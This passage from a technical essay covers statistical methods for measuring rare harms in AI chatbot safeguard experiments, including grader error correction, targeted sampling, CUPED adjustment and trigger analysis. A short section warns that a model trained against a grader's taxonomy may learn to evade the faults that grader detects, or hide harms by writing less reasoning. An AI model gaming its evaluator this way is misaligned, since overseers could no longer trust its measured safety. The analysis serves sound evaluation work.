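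*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes a closely related estimator that replaces each of the grader's labels with the chance that a person would call the reply unsafe. In the example, a flagged reply would count as 0.083 of an unsafe reply and an unflagged one as 0.00001. The estimator then averages these values and uses the human labels to correct the average.

These methods remain valid even with a poor grader, but they need human labels from a random sample of the traffic the developer wants to measure. They also assume the human labels are correct. If clinicians would disagree about a reply, the estimate describes how often the clinicians who labelled the sample object, and a different panel might give a different rate.

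A poor grader saves very little human work. A developer using only human labels would need about a million of them to estimate the rate in the example with a standard error of 10 per cent. PPI++ would reduce that to about 930,000, however many turns the grader had labelled. If the grader's specificity were 99.99 per cent, the number would be about 570,000. The original method, with λ fixed at 1, would require about ten times as many labels as human counting alone, because it would bring all the random variation in false alarms into the estimate.

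### Having people reread the flags

A random human sample consists almost entirely of replies that the grader correctly did not flag. The false alarms, which cause most of the noise, are all among the flagged replies, and there are only about 1,090 of those per million turns. If people reread every flagged reply and discarded the false alarms, the developer would need 3.9 million turns per arm instead of 52 million, with about 4,300 flagged replies to check in each arm.

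This calculation assumes that the readers are always right, but the clinicians' rate of agreement suggests that they would make mistakes. Flagged replies are likely to include many borderline cases. In the control arm, about 350 of the flags would be real and 3,900 would be false. A reader who misjudged 15 per cent of each kind would confirm about 300 unsafe replies and 590 harmless ones, so most of the confirmed cases would still be false alarms. Three readers who made independent mistakes at that rate and decided by majority would confirm about 330 unsafe replies and 240 harmless ones. The improvement would be smaller if the readers shared a misunderstanding of the taxonomy.

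### When the intervention changes the grader's mistakes

Safety interventions often change the style of replies as well as their content. A model may become warmer, write shorter answers or add a helpline number whenever sadness comes up. If the grader treats a helpline number as a sign that a reply is safe, it will wrongly flag fewer replies in the treatment arm, even if the safeguard has prevented no harm. Statisticians call this differential error because the error rate differs between the groups being compared.

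When a harm is rare, even a tiny difference in the false-positive rate between arms can distort the estimated effect. Suppose the safeguard in the example prevents no harm, but the new style lowers the false-positive rate from 100 to 90 per 100,000. Flags fall by 9 per cent. If the developer applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity, the estimated harm in the treatment arm falls below zero, and the safeguard appears to have eliminated the problem. Conversely, a rise in the false-positive rate from 100 to 101.8 per 100,000 would hide the whole benefit of a safeguard that prevented a fifth of the unsafe replies.

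A larger sample shrinks the random error but not the difference in the grader's error rates between groups, so the false result becomes more statistically significant as the experiment grows.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the assumption that lets a developer calibrate a grader once with the Rogan–Gladen method and reuse the results for other models. A safeguard experiment relies on the same assumption if it uses one set of grader error rates for both arms. Computing a separate prediction-powered estimate for each arm, with human labels from that arm, avoids this assumption but requires the full number of human labels in each arm.

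Training can weaken the assumption further. OpenAI says that its taxonomies help it both to teach the model and to track its performance. This applies one standard throughout, but a model trained to satisfy a taxonomy may learn to avoid the faults that a grader using that taxonomy detects while keeping those it misses. In OpenAI's automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of compliant replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent after the October 2025 update, so bad replies fell by 89 per cent. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found only 39 per cent fewer bad replies. The two comparisons used different older models, so the gap doesn't prove that the automated grader was too generous. To find out, clinicians would have to grade the same replies as the automated grader.

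A grader may also favour models that resemble it. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model grade replies from 15 models made by four companies, without telling it where the replies came from. They acknowledge that it might still have favoured OpenAI's models, since these share policies and safety systems. When they repeated the grading with OpenAI's o3, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on the particular grader, but both graders came from OpenAI and could share a preference. A stable ranking is also weak evidence that either grader's false-positive rate is the same for every model, which a comparison of rare harms requires.

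A grader's mistakes depend partly on the information it is given. Sheahan and Carroll used public conversations to predict rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. When they hid the models' written reasoning from the grader, the average error of the predictions rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for one type of misbehaviour, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled. An intervention that made a model write less of its reasoning could therefore appear to reduce a harm when it had only made that harm harder for the grader to detect.

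### Blinded relabelling in both arms

The most direct check for differential error is to have people relabel replies from both arms without knowing which arm each came from. The developer draws flagged and unflagged replies at random from each arm, removes model names, dates and the grader's verdicts, and shuffles them together. At least two people label each reply independently, and a third settles disagreements. The developer then calculates the grader's error rates separately for each arm. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) uses part of this design to test model graders on posts from the social network Bluesky. It samples posts that Bluesky's moderators flagged and posts they did not, and two people label each post independently.

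Blinding works less well when the intervention is visible in the replies. If every treated reply ends with a helpline number, the readers will soon work out which replies were treated. Cutting the number would restore the blinding but might remove what makes the reply adequate. The developer can instead have some readers label the complete replies and others label the shortened ones, to see whether the number alone changes the labels.

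Relabelling the flagged replies can show whether false alarms have changed, but not whether the grader is missing more unsafe replies than before. If its sensitivity were 90 per cent in the control arm and 72 per cent in the treatment arm, a useless safeguard would seem to prevent a fifth of the harm, even after people had discarded every false alarm. The missed replies are among the unflagged ones, of which only about 10 in a million are unsafe, so the readers would expect to find one in a random sample of 100,000.

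### Choosing which turns to label

A cheap classifier can make the search more efficient by giving every turn a score for how likely it is to be unsafe. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the traffic into bands, or strata, by score, labels a random sample from each and combines the results:

estimated rate = (share of traffic in band 1 × unsafe rate in band 1) + (share in band 2 × unsafe rate in band 2) + …

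Suppose 10 million turns contain 1,000 unsafe replies, and 900 of these are among the 100,000 turns with the highest scores. The developer can afford 100,000 careful labels from people or an expensive model. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 10 unsafe replies, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be about 32 per cent of the true rate. With 23,000 labels among the high-scoring turns and 77,000 among the remaining turns, the standard error falls to about 13 per cent. A simple random sample would need about 600,000 labels to match that.

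Three-quarters of the labels go to turns that the classifier scores as harmless, because each label there represents about 129 turns and a single unsafe reply raises the estimated total by 129. The developer would expect to find about 0.8 unsafe replies among the labelled turns in that band, so the estimate depends heavily on whether it finds none, one or two. With so few events, the usual bell-curve interval is unreliable. A better classifier would help more than further labels. If it placed 99 per cent of the unsafe replies in the high-scoring band, stratification would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of about 25 instead of 6.

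Importance sampling applies the same idea without bands. The developer gives each turn i its own probability q of being chosen for labelling, higher for turns with higher scores. Each label y is 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a harmless one. With N turns in total, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over the labelled turns

An unsafe reply that had a 1 in 4 chance of selection counts as 4, and one that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100, which corrects for the deliberate imbalance in the sample. For a given number of labels, the variance is lowest when a turn's selection probability q is proportional to the square root of its chance of being unsafe. A bad classifier makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as every turn has some chance of selection. If the developer labels only the highest-scoring turns, the estimate omits any harm the classifier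 misses.

The classifier may score the new style of reply differently, but the developer knows each turn's probability of selection and can also use the weights to correct for this when comparing arms. The labels still have to be equally accurate in both arms.

OpenAI has developed a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) to evaluate model safety more efficiently. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple model that turns this list into a probability, so scoring millions of conversations takes little compute. LASER combines these classifiers with slower, more expensive reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the reasoning model labels a batch, the classifier learns from those labels, and its new scores determine the next batch.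 Such a loop can find many examples of a rare failure, but to estimate the failure's rate from them, the developer also needs to know each conversation's probability of being sampled.

*GPT-4o as the Gold Standard* (2024) used this kind of loop to train an inexpensive classifier to imitate GPT-4o's decisions about which texts to keep in a training set. It chose the texts for GPT-4o to label according to what the classifier still needed to learn, which took less than a sixth as many labels as random selection. However, the classifier was built to filter text, and a classifier can be good enough for filtering without giving an accurate count of rare harms.

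A weak signal barely reduces the number of labels needed to estimate a rate. In another project, OpenAI had models look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain problems. This signal helps investigators discover failures that no taxonomy yet describes. But if one conversation in ten showed such a change, sampling these conversations more heavily would reduce the labels needed by less than 2 per cent.

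All these methods make unsafe replies easier to find in existing traffic, but they can't increase the number of them. Methods that generate new replies, such as the one in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, can produce more cases to study, but they can't add events to a live experiment. With a million turns in each arm, the experiment would have only 32 per cent power to detect the 20 per cent fall, even if a perfect grader labelled every turn. Targeted sampling could bring the developer close to that power with far fewer labels, but reaching 80 per cent power would still require 3.5 million turns in each arm.

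## Removing noise with data from before the experiment

Two randomly chosen groups of users always differ a little before an experiment begins. One may contain more people who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, and most of them will keep doing so regardless of the safeguard. If the developer has records from before the start, it can measure this difference and subtract its predicted effect from the result. Statisticians call this covariate adjustment, where a covariate is a fact about each user that the experiment can't have changed. Online companies mostly use a version called CUPED ("Controlled-experiment Using Pre-Experiment Data"). It can halve the variance of a metric such as time spent, but it barely reduces the variance of metrics for rare harms.

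### How CUPED works

Let D be the difference between the averages of the treatment and control arms during the experiment, and let B be the difference between the same two groups in the period before it. The CUPED estimate is:

adjusted difference = D − θB

The developer chooses the number θ (theta). Any fixed choice leaves the estimate unbiased, because the earlier data predate the safeguard and assignment to the arms was random. Over all possible random assignments, B averages zero, and so does θB. The adjusted difference, like D, therefore averages to the true effect. This argument needs no assumption about how past and present behaviour are related, as Deng, Hagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Augmentation to Decomposition*.

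The choice of θ does affect the noise. The variance of the adjusted difference is:

Var(D − θB) = Var(D) + θ²Var(B) − 2θCov(D, B)

Cov(D, B), the covariance, measures how far the two differences move together. The expression is a quadratic in θ, and its slope is zero when 2θVar(B) = 2Cov(D, B). The best choice is therefore θ = Cov(D, B)/Var(B). Putting this value back into the formula gives:

smallest variance = Var(D) × (1 − correlation²)

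The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of Var(D) × Var(B). For a simple average with equal arms, it roughly equals the correlation between each user's earlier and later values, so the developer can estimate it from old logs.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safeguard makes people use its chatbot less. Each arm has 20,000 users, weekly use has a standard deviation of 100 minutes both before and during the experiment, and the correlation between a user's earlier and later use is 0.7. Without adjustment, the standard error of the difference between arms is 1 minute. Since 0.7² is 0.49, CUPED removes 49 per cent of the variance, which reduces the standard error to 0.71 minutes and the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 minutes to 2.0. Without CUPED, the developer would need almost twice as many users to detect an effect that small.

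Suppose the treatment arm used the chatbot 1.2 minutes less than the control arm during the experiment, but 1.0 minute more before it. In this example, θ is 0.7, so the adjusted difference is −1.2 − 0.7 × 1.0 = −1.9 minutes. The raw difference is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, but the adjusted difference is 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant.

Subtracting the whole earlier difference (θ = 1) would remove only 40 per cent of the variance. It corrects too much, because unusually heavy users tend to drift back towards the average. If the correlation were below 0.5, it would add noise.

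### Results at online companies

CUPED comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) reported that the method cut variance there by about 50 per cent, so an experiment could reach the same power with half the users or in half the time.

The gain depends heavily on the product. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* expresses it as an "effective traffic multiplier", 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance that the earlier data explain. A multiplier of 1.2 means CUPED reduces noise as much as 20 per cent more traffic would. In a 12-week sample of week-long experiments, more than 55 per cent of the metrics in one part of a Microsoft product had a multiplier above 1.2. In another part of the same product, more than 68 per cent had a multiplier of 1.05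 or less.

A few extreme users can dominate a metric's variance. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues, 2026) examines spending on live streams at the social network ShareChat. CUPED cut the variance by about 48 per cent but saved only about 17 per cent of the traffic needed for a given level of confidence. The researchers then divided users into groups by past spending, applied CUPED within each group and combined the results, weighting each group by its share of the platform's users. This saved 45 per cent of the traffic. But the combined figure gives the biggest spenders very little weight, so the researchers advise against it when a change targets those users. For the same reason, the method would suit a general change to a chatbot better than a safeguard for the few people who use the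 chatbot most compulsively.

Some experiments randomise groups or periods instead of individual users. In a switchback experiment, for example, a whole region alternates between the old system and the new one. In *CUPED on Steroids*, Pankratev and Arora (2026) achieved a sizeable further reduction in noise in such designs by using several earlier periods, the time of day and the identity of each group. They also derived an upper limit on the variance that any covariate adjustment can remove.

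### Freedman's criticism and Lin's reply

Long before CUPED, researchers adjusted experimental results with linear regression. They fitted an equation in which the outcome depends on the user's arm and on the covariate, and used the coefficient on the arm as their estimate of the effect. When the arms are equal in size and the samples are large, this gives the same estimate as CUPED.

In 2008 the statistician David Freedman attacked the practice. He showed that adjustment can make an estimate less precise, that the usual formula for its standard error can be wrong, and that the estimate is slightly biased in small samples. Linear regression relies on assumptions about how outcomes arise, and in Freedman's words, "randomization does not justify the assumptions behind the OLS model". (OLS, ordinary least squares, is the standard way to fit a regression.)

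Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, replied that these problems are minor or easy to fix when samples are large. The analyst should give each arm its own slope, because the covariate may predict outcomes differently with and without the treatment, and should use robust standard errors, which remain valid even if the true relationship is not a straight line. In large samples, the adjusted estimate is then at least as precise as the raw one. Lin explains why with an old example from survey sampling. A researcher who wants the average area of a plant's leaves weighs all of them but measures the area of only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, their areas are probably smaller than average too, and a correction based on weight helps even if area is not exactly proportional to weight.

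Freedman's warning matters most when the arms are unequal, as they are when a developer first tries a safeguard on a small share of users. Suppose 10 per cent of users get the safeguard, and past behaviour explains half the variance of the metric in the control arm. In the treatment arm, the safeguard removes that half and leaves only the variance that past behaviour doesn't explain. A single θ estimated from all users would mostly reflect the control arm. Using it to adjust both arms would add noise to the small treatment arm and raise the variance of the estimated effect by 57 per cent compared with no adjustment. The best single θ gives more weight to the smaller arm, whose average is noisier, and here it would lower the variance by about 1 per cent.

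This risk is real but small in practice. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when TikTok's owner, ByteDance, estimated one θ from the full sample, the standard error more than tripled in about 0.1 per cent of experiments. Booking, Statsig and Walmart also estimate one θ from the full sample. Zhang, Wan and Qin (2025) prove in *Bridging Control Variates and Regression Adjustment in A/B Testing* that using a separate θ for each arm gives exactly the same estimate as Lin's regression. They add that, with separate θs, the usual formula can give a variance that is too small if the developer wants to draw conclusions about future users as well as those in the experiment. Their correction adds the squared difference between the two values of θ, multiplied by the covariate's variance and divided by the number of users.

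Lin still sees two good reasons to prefer raw estimates. They are easier to understand, and they prevent the analyst from trying different sets of covariates until one gives a welcome result. A developer can address both concerns by choosing the covariates before the experiment and publishing the raw difference next to the adjusted one.

### Machine-learned predictions as covariates

A user's past value of the same metric is only one possible predictor. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes a broader method that includes Lin's adjustment as a special case and also allows nonlinear predictions. The developer can train a model to predict each user's outcome from everything it knows about users from before the experiment, then use the prediction as the covariate.

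A flexible model can overfit. If it learns from a user's outcome and then predicts that same outcome, its prediction may reproduce the outcome, including any effect of the safeguard. Subtracting the prediction would then remove part of the effect. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, avoid this with cross-fitting. They split the users at random into two or more groups and predict each group's outcomes with a model trained only on the others. They then put the predictions into Lin's regression instead of subtracting them. If the predictions are useless, the regression gives them a slope near zero, so in large samples a bad model doesn't make the estimate worse.

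On 48 metrics that Facebook commonly monitors, this method reduced variance by over 70 per cent compared with the raw difference, and by about 19 per cent compared with adjusting for the metric's own past values. Most of the gain therefore came from the simpler adjustment. The online shop Etsy uses a related method called CUPAC. As Lin and Crespo (2024) explain in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data*, companies often train its model in advance on historical data, which makes cross-fitting unnecessary. They also add data collected during the experiment, which predict the outcome better but may contain part of the effect.

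Medical trials usually have fewer participants and much less information about each of them. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, reanalysed 50 trials with a total of about 29,000 participants. Adjusting for covariates reduced variance by a median of 13.3 per cent for continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and 4.6 per cent for yes-or-no outcomes. Machine learning added no precision, and one of the two machine-learning methods failed to produce a result in up to 12 per cent of the analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, while ordinary linear regression never failed. Such failures can happen when an outcome is rare, because a training group may contain no events for the model to learn from.

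### Why rare harms gain almost nothing

Better models can't solve the main problem with rare harms, which would remain even if the developer knew every user's exact risk.

Consider a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user receives at least one unsafe reply during the experiment. If this happens to a share p of users, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). Now suppose the developer knows each user's risk, r. Each user will still either have the event or not, and this uncertainty has a variance of r(1 − r), which no data from before the experiment can remove. The total variance is the average of r(1 − r) plus the variance of r across users. Adjustment can remove only the second part:

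largest share of variance removed = Var(r) / p(1 − p)

*Quantifying and Calibrating Precision Gain From Covariate Adjustment in Clinical Trials* (Hammerschmied, Stock and Schnuerch, 2026) derives this limit for a single arm. The share is almost the same for the difference between two equal arms when the effect is small.

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has the event, and 1 per cent of users account for half of the events. The risk in that group is 0.00005/0.01, or 0.5 per cent. For everyone else it is about 0.005 per cent. When a share q of users has one risk and the rest have another, the variance of the risk is q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the two:

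Var(r) = 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.00500 − 0.00005)² = 0.00000024

Dividing by p(1 − p), which is almost exactly 0.0001, gives 0.0024. Knowing exactly which users are high-risk therefore removes about 0.24 per cent of the variance. An experiment that needed 10 million users without adjustment would need about 24,000 fewer with it.

This is small because 199 out of 200 people in the high-risk group won't have the event, even though they are about 100 times as likely as others to have it, and the developer can't tell in advance who will. The next table keeps the base rate at 1 in 10,000 and varies how concentrated the harm is.

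| Size of high-risk group | Share of events in the group | Risk within the group | Most variance that adjustment can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 50% | 0.5% | 0.24% |
| 1% of users | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% of users | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% of users | 90% | 9% | 8.1% |
| 0.02% of users | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The share of variance removed cannot exceed the highest risk any user faces. If no user's risk r is above M, then r² is at most M × r for every user, so the average of r² is at most M × p, where p is the average risk. The variance of r is that average minus p², so it is at most p(M − p). Dividing by the outcome's variance, p(1 − p), gives the share removed, which is therefore at most M. To halve the variance, the developer would have to identify people with at least an even chance of harm, and a developer who could do that should protect those people rather than use the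 predictions only to narrow a confidence interval.

How much variance earlier data can remove depends as much on the base rate of the harm as on how concentrated it is among users. Suppose 1 per cent of users accounted for half of the events. Knowing exactly which users were in that group would remove 24 per cent of the variance if the harm affected 1 user in 100, but only 2.4 per cent if it affected 1 in 1,000.

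Adjustment can help more if the metric counts every unsafe reply and the same people receive them repeatedly. In the earlier example, with 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.1 between turns from the same user, repetition raised the number of turns needed per arm from 30 million to 87 million. If the correlation came entirely from lasting differences between users, and the developer knew each user's risk exactly, adjustment would reduce that to about 27 million. This would remove the noise caused by repetition but very little of the chance variation in a small count. Real predictions would remove less noise, particularly for people whose crisis began after the experiment did.

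Knowing who is at high risk is much more useful for deciding which turns to label.

### Where adjustment helps safety work

Safeguards also have side effects, many of which are common enough for CUPED to work well. A stricter model may refuse more harmless requests, cut conversations short or annoy people. Refusals, session length and satisfaction ratings all depend partly on people's lasting habits, such as what they ask about and how generously they rate answers.

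Suppose half of all users have a 5 per cent chance of a refusal in a given week, and the other half, who ask about medicines or computer security, have a 35 per cent chance. The overall rate is 20 per cent, and the variance of the risk is 0.15², or 0.0225. Dividing this by the variance of the outcome, 0.2 × 0.8, gives a gain of 14 per cent, nearly 60 times that in the rare-harm example. Counting each user's refusals, instead of recording only whether there were any, could raise the gain further.

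The earlier data don't need to be very accurate. If an older, cruder grader labelled the refusals from before the experiment, its mistakes affect both groups alike on average. They weaken the correlation between the earlier and later data, so the adjustment removes less noise, but they don't bias the estimate. Labels collected during the experiment still have to meet the usual standard.

Because adjustment helps with common side effects but not with rare harms, a developer can usually measure a safeguard's side effects much better than its benefits. The experiment with 20,000 users per arm could detect a two-minute change in weekly use. If the harm affected 1 user in 10,000, the same experiment would produce about two events in the control arm, too few to show a benefit even if the safeguard prevented every one. A company that acted only on statistically significant results might withdraw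 a safeguard that works, because it would see a small drop in use and no significant reduction in harm.

Adjusting for a strong predictor of a common outcome can also fail to improve precision. Hammerschmied and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials of 500 people each, in which one covariate explained about 26 per cent of the variance in each arm. Adjusting for it did not make the estimated difference between the arms any more precise, although it cut the variance of their ratio by 10 per cent. The covariate marked the people with the highest risk in the control arm, but the treatment worked so well on them that they had the lowest risk in the treatment arm. If chance put too many of these people in the control arm, and so too few in the treatment arm, the measured risk would be too high in both arms, and the errors would cancel out in the difference. A new refusal policy could have this effect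 if it stopped refusing the people the old policy refused most and began refusing the others.

### New users and unreliable histories

New users have no earlier data, so adjusting for past behaviour can't reduce their share of the noise. If 40 per cent of users are new and the correlation for the rest is 0.7, the variance falls by about 29 per cent instead of 49, assuming that new and existing users have similar averages and equally variable behaviour. The developer shouldn't leave new users out, because the safeguard may affect them differently. It also shouldn't simply record their past use as zero, which would treat them like long-standing customers who had stopped using the product. ShareChat put new users and people who had never spent money in a group of their own. A regression can do something similar with a covariate that marks users without a history. Facts known at sign-up, such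 as country, device and account type, may recover some of the lost precision.

Histories may also be incomplete because people delete conversations, switch off chat history or use the product without an account. Gaps from before the random assignment only weaken the correlation, but gaps that appear afterwards can bias the result. Suppose a safeguard's warnings lead 2 per cent of the treatment arm to delete their histories, and these people had used the chatbot for 300 minutes a week. If the analyst extracts the earlier data only at the end and counts the missing histories as zero, the treatment arm's past average falls by 6 minutes. With θ at 0.7, the adjustment adds about 4 minutes to the estimated effect, nearly six times the standard error in the earlier example. The developer can prevent this by calculating the covariates before assignment and saving only the totals it needs. If its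 privacy rules require erasing those totals when a user deletes a conversation, it should drop the covariate or use one that deletion doesn't affect.

The estimate is also biased if users saw the safeguard during the "before" period. A company may test a safeguard in a pilot and then keep the same users in the same arms for the main experiment. If the safeguard had already cut weekly use by 2 minutes during the pilot, and the covariate came from that period, B would be about −2 on average instead of zero. CUPED would subtract 0.7 × (−2), and a true effect of −2 minutes would appear as −0.6. A smaller bias arises when users join an experiment on different days but the "before" period ends on one fixed date, after some of them have already seen the safeguard.

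The developer should therefore end the earlier period before anyone's first exposure, or randomly assign the users again. After a new random assignment, both arms contain about equal proportions of people from the pilot, so their exposure no longer biases the adjustment, though any lasting effects of the pilot remain part of their behaviour. The developer can also test whether B is larger than chance would explain. In the example with 20,000 users per arm, B has a standard error of 1 minute, so a difference of 5 minutes before the experiment would almost certainly mean the assignment had failed or the covariate was contaminated. A difference of 2 minutes could easily be due to chance, so this check can miss a bias as large as the effect the developer is trying to measure.

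## Splitting a metric to isolate the part an intervention can change

Covariate adjustment reduces noise by using data on what users did before an experiment. A developer can often remove far more noise by using what it knows about the safeguard, especially which conversations the safeguard can't affect. Those conversations add noise to the comparison between arms but no information about the safeguard.

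Suppose a safeguard acts in 0.2 per cent of conversations and raises a quality score there by 0.05 standard deviations. Averaged over all traffic, the effect is diluted to 0.002 × 0.05, or 0.0001 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula, a test on all traffic needs about 1.6 billion conversations per arm. A test restricted to conversations where the safeguard acts needs only about 6,300 per arm, and the developer would find that many in about 3.1 million conversations. The restriction makes the effect 500 times larger, which divides the required sample by 500 squared, but only one conversation in 500 counts, so the test needs 500 times less traffic overall.

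### Trigger analysis

The difficulty is to find the matching conversations in the control arm, where the safeguard never acts. Trigger analysis solves this with silent logging:

1. The developer assigns users to arms at random and runs the safeguard's classifier on every message in both. In the treatment arm the safeguard acts when the classifier fires. In the control arm the system only records that it would have acted.
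2. The developer finds each user's first trigger, real or silent, and leaves out users who have none.
3. It discards everything before that moment and compares everything after it, including later conversations in which the classifier doesn't fire.
4. To get the effect on all users, it multiplies the result by the share of users who triggered.

The comparison starts at the first trigger because both arms have had the same product until then. Afterwards the safeguard may change what people write. Suppose 100 users trigger it in each arm. Eighty are mild cases, who get an unsafe reply 5 per cent of the time, and 20 are severe cases, who get one 30 per cent of the time. In the treatment arm, a warning leads 60 of the mild cases to drop the subject and changes nothing else. At the next round of triggers, the control arm has 10 unsafe replies to 100 messages and the treatment arm has 7 to 40.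 The warning has prevented three unsafe replies, but a developer who compared all triggered messages would find a rate of 17.5 per cent in the treatment arm against 10 per cent in the control arm, and would conclude that the warning did harm.

Two arms of equal size should have about the same number of users who trigger. If 6,300 users triggered in one arm and 6,000 in the other, the gap would be 2.7 standard errors, and the developer should look for a logging fault before believing any result. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, warn that complicated trigger conditions often produce such mismatches and make the analysis untrustworthy.

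The 500-fold reduction in sample size applies to scores that every conversation has, but not to counts of a rare harm, because a conversation with no chance of harm adds no events and therefore no noise. For counts, the required sample shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 divided by the share of counted events that fall in triggered conversations. If the classifier catches 90 per cent of the unsafe replies and the grader makes no mistakes, trigger analysis reduces the required sample by only about a tenth.

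But graders do make mistakes, and most of their false alarms fall outside the triggered turns. Take the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent, and a harm that affects 1 reply in 10,000. Suppose the safeguard's classifier fires on 0.2 per cent of turns, which contain 90 per cent of the unsafe replies, and the safeguard prevents a fifth of those. The developer needs about 65 million turns per arm if it counts flags in all traffic, but only about 4.5 million if it counts just the flags in triggered turns. Triggered turns are harder to grade, but even with a specificity of 99 per cent on them, the developer would need under 6 million turns per arm.

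### When only the treatment arm shows who triggers

Some safeguards take effect only if the user accepts them. With Trusted Contact, for example, OpenAI can see who turns the feature on, but it can't see who in a control arm without the feature would have turned it on. Deng and colleagues call this one-sided triggering. Comparing the people who accepted with the whole control arm would be misleading, because people who accept differ from people who don't.

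Their method uses the people who declined. If the feature had no effect on them, they should differ only by chance from the people in the control arm who would have declined. The developer can subtract that chance difference, much as CUPED subtracts a difference from before the experiment. First it trains a model on the treatment arm to predict, from earlier data, how likely each user is to accept. It then applies the model to the control arm and weights each person there by the predicted probability of declining. The estimate is:

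adjusted difference = raw difference − θ × (average among decliners in the treatment arm − weighted average in the control arm)

The developer chooses θ as in CUPED. When few people accept, decliners make up most of the sample, so the raw difference and the bracketed term share most of their noise.

Deng and colleagues tried this on an experiment with 2.5 million users, in which only 5 per cent of those offered a new feature activated it. Ordinary regression adjustment cut the variance 8.5-fold. The new method cut it 125-fold, but the bracketed term, which should have been close to zero, was further from zero than chance could explain. The people who activated the feature evidently differed from the others in ways that the 31 earlier variables missed. The researchers then added two measures of how active people were during the experiment. Analysts normally exclude such measures because a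 treatment can change them, but here neither the decliners nor the control arm had used the feature. The second version passed the check and still cut the variance 58.8-fold.

Adding more such measures makes the method safer but less useful. At the extreme, the developer could choose weights that make the two averages equal. The bracketed term would then always be zero and remove no noise.

The method assumes that, among users who look alike in the data, those who would accept the feature and those who would decline it would have fared equally well without it. This is doubtful for a crisis feature that asks users to name a trusted contact. People who accept have someone they can name, while some who decline may not, and a chatbot company may know little about who is isolated. The invitation may also affect people who decline it, if being asked whom they trust makes them think about calling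 that person.

In one simulation with an important variable missing, the method's estimates averaged 0.0797, while the true effect was 0.0750. The standard error was 0.002, so a 95 per cent interval would have contained the true effect about 36 per cent of the time. The typical error was still about half that of the ordinary comparison. A developer might accept this bias when choosing between two designs, but not when publishing a confidence interval.

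### Dividing the metric in two

Trigger analysis sorts users or conversations into affected and unaffected. Metric decomposition does the same to the metric:

M = M1 + M2

M1 is a part that the intervention should barely change, and M2 is the rest. The difference between the arms splits in the same way, into D1 and D2. In *From Augmentation to Decomposition*, Deng and colleagues call D1 "approximately null" because, unlike a difference from before the experiment, its true value may not be exactly zero. They estimate the total effect as:

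estimate = D2 + θ × D1

With θ at 1, this is the ordinary comparison. With θ at 0, the developer ignores M1 altogether, which removes its noise but also any real effect on it. The best value depends on how much M1 has really moved in past experiments. Let V be the variance of those true effects on M1, N the variance of the noise in D1, and C the covariance between the noise in D1 and the noise in D2. If the true effects average zero over many experiments, the mean squared error of the estimate is:

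(1 − θ)² × V + θ² × N + 2θ × C + noise variance of D2

The first term is the bias from discounting real effects on M1, and the others are noise. Setting the slope to zero gives θ = (V − C)/(V + N). If M1 never moves, V is zero and the formula reduces to CUPED's.

The researchers tested this on 25 early experiments with search ranking at Airbnb, each lasting about a week on a small share of traffic. The metric was bookings per guest. For every search, they compared the results the old and new ranking systems would have given. If both put the booked listing in nearly the same place, the guest would probably have booked it either way, so that booking (or the fraction of it they attributed to the search) went into M1. In scaled units, the noise variance was about 4.0 for M1 and 0.8 for M2. The whole metric gave 4 statistically significant results, while M2 alone and the best θ each gave 8.

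Given the reported variances, the best θ is about 0.09. The mean squared error is 5.2 for the ordinary comparison, 1.39 if the developer ignores M1, and 1.35 with the best θ, so nearly all the gain comes from dropping M1, the noisy part.

In the same figures, the true effects on M1 and M2 tended to have opposite signs, with a correlation of about −0.57. Some of the bookings a new ranking seemed to gain in M2 were apparently lost from M1. The total effect was on average about four-fifths of the effect on M2, though these estimates rest on only 25 experiments. The eight significant results therefore show that M2 changed, but the effect on all bookings was probably smaller.

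A safety metric could have the same problem. If a safeguard stops the model from answering dangerous questions asked directly, some users will rephrase them as fiction. A developer who put fiction in M1 would count the prevented answers but ignore the new answers to questions rephrased as fiction.

### Using the overlap between two systems

Several methods published in the past two years extend this idea to systems that choose at random among possible actions, as recommendation systems often do. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, starts from the observation that when two policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise to the comparison but no information about which policy is better.

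Suppose that, in one kind of conversation, the old system adds a crisis message 10 per cent of the time and the new one 20 per cent. An ordinary experiment compares everyone in one arm with everyone in the other, although 90 per cent of the new system's choices could just as well have come from the old one. Jeunen's estimator treats the experiment as one system that mixes the two policies, and gives each outcome a weight:

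weight = (new probability − old probability) / probability in the mixture

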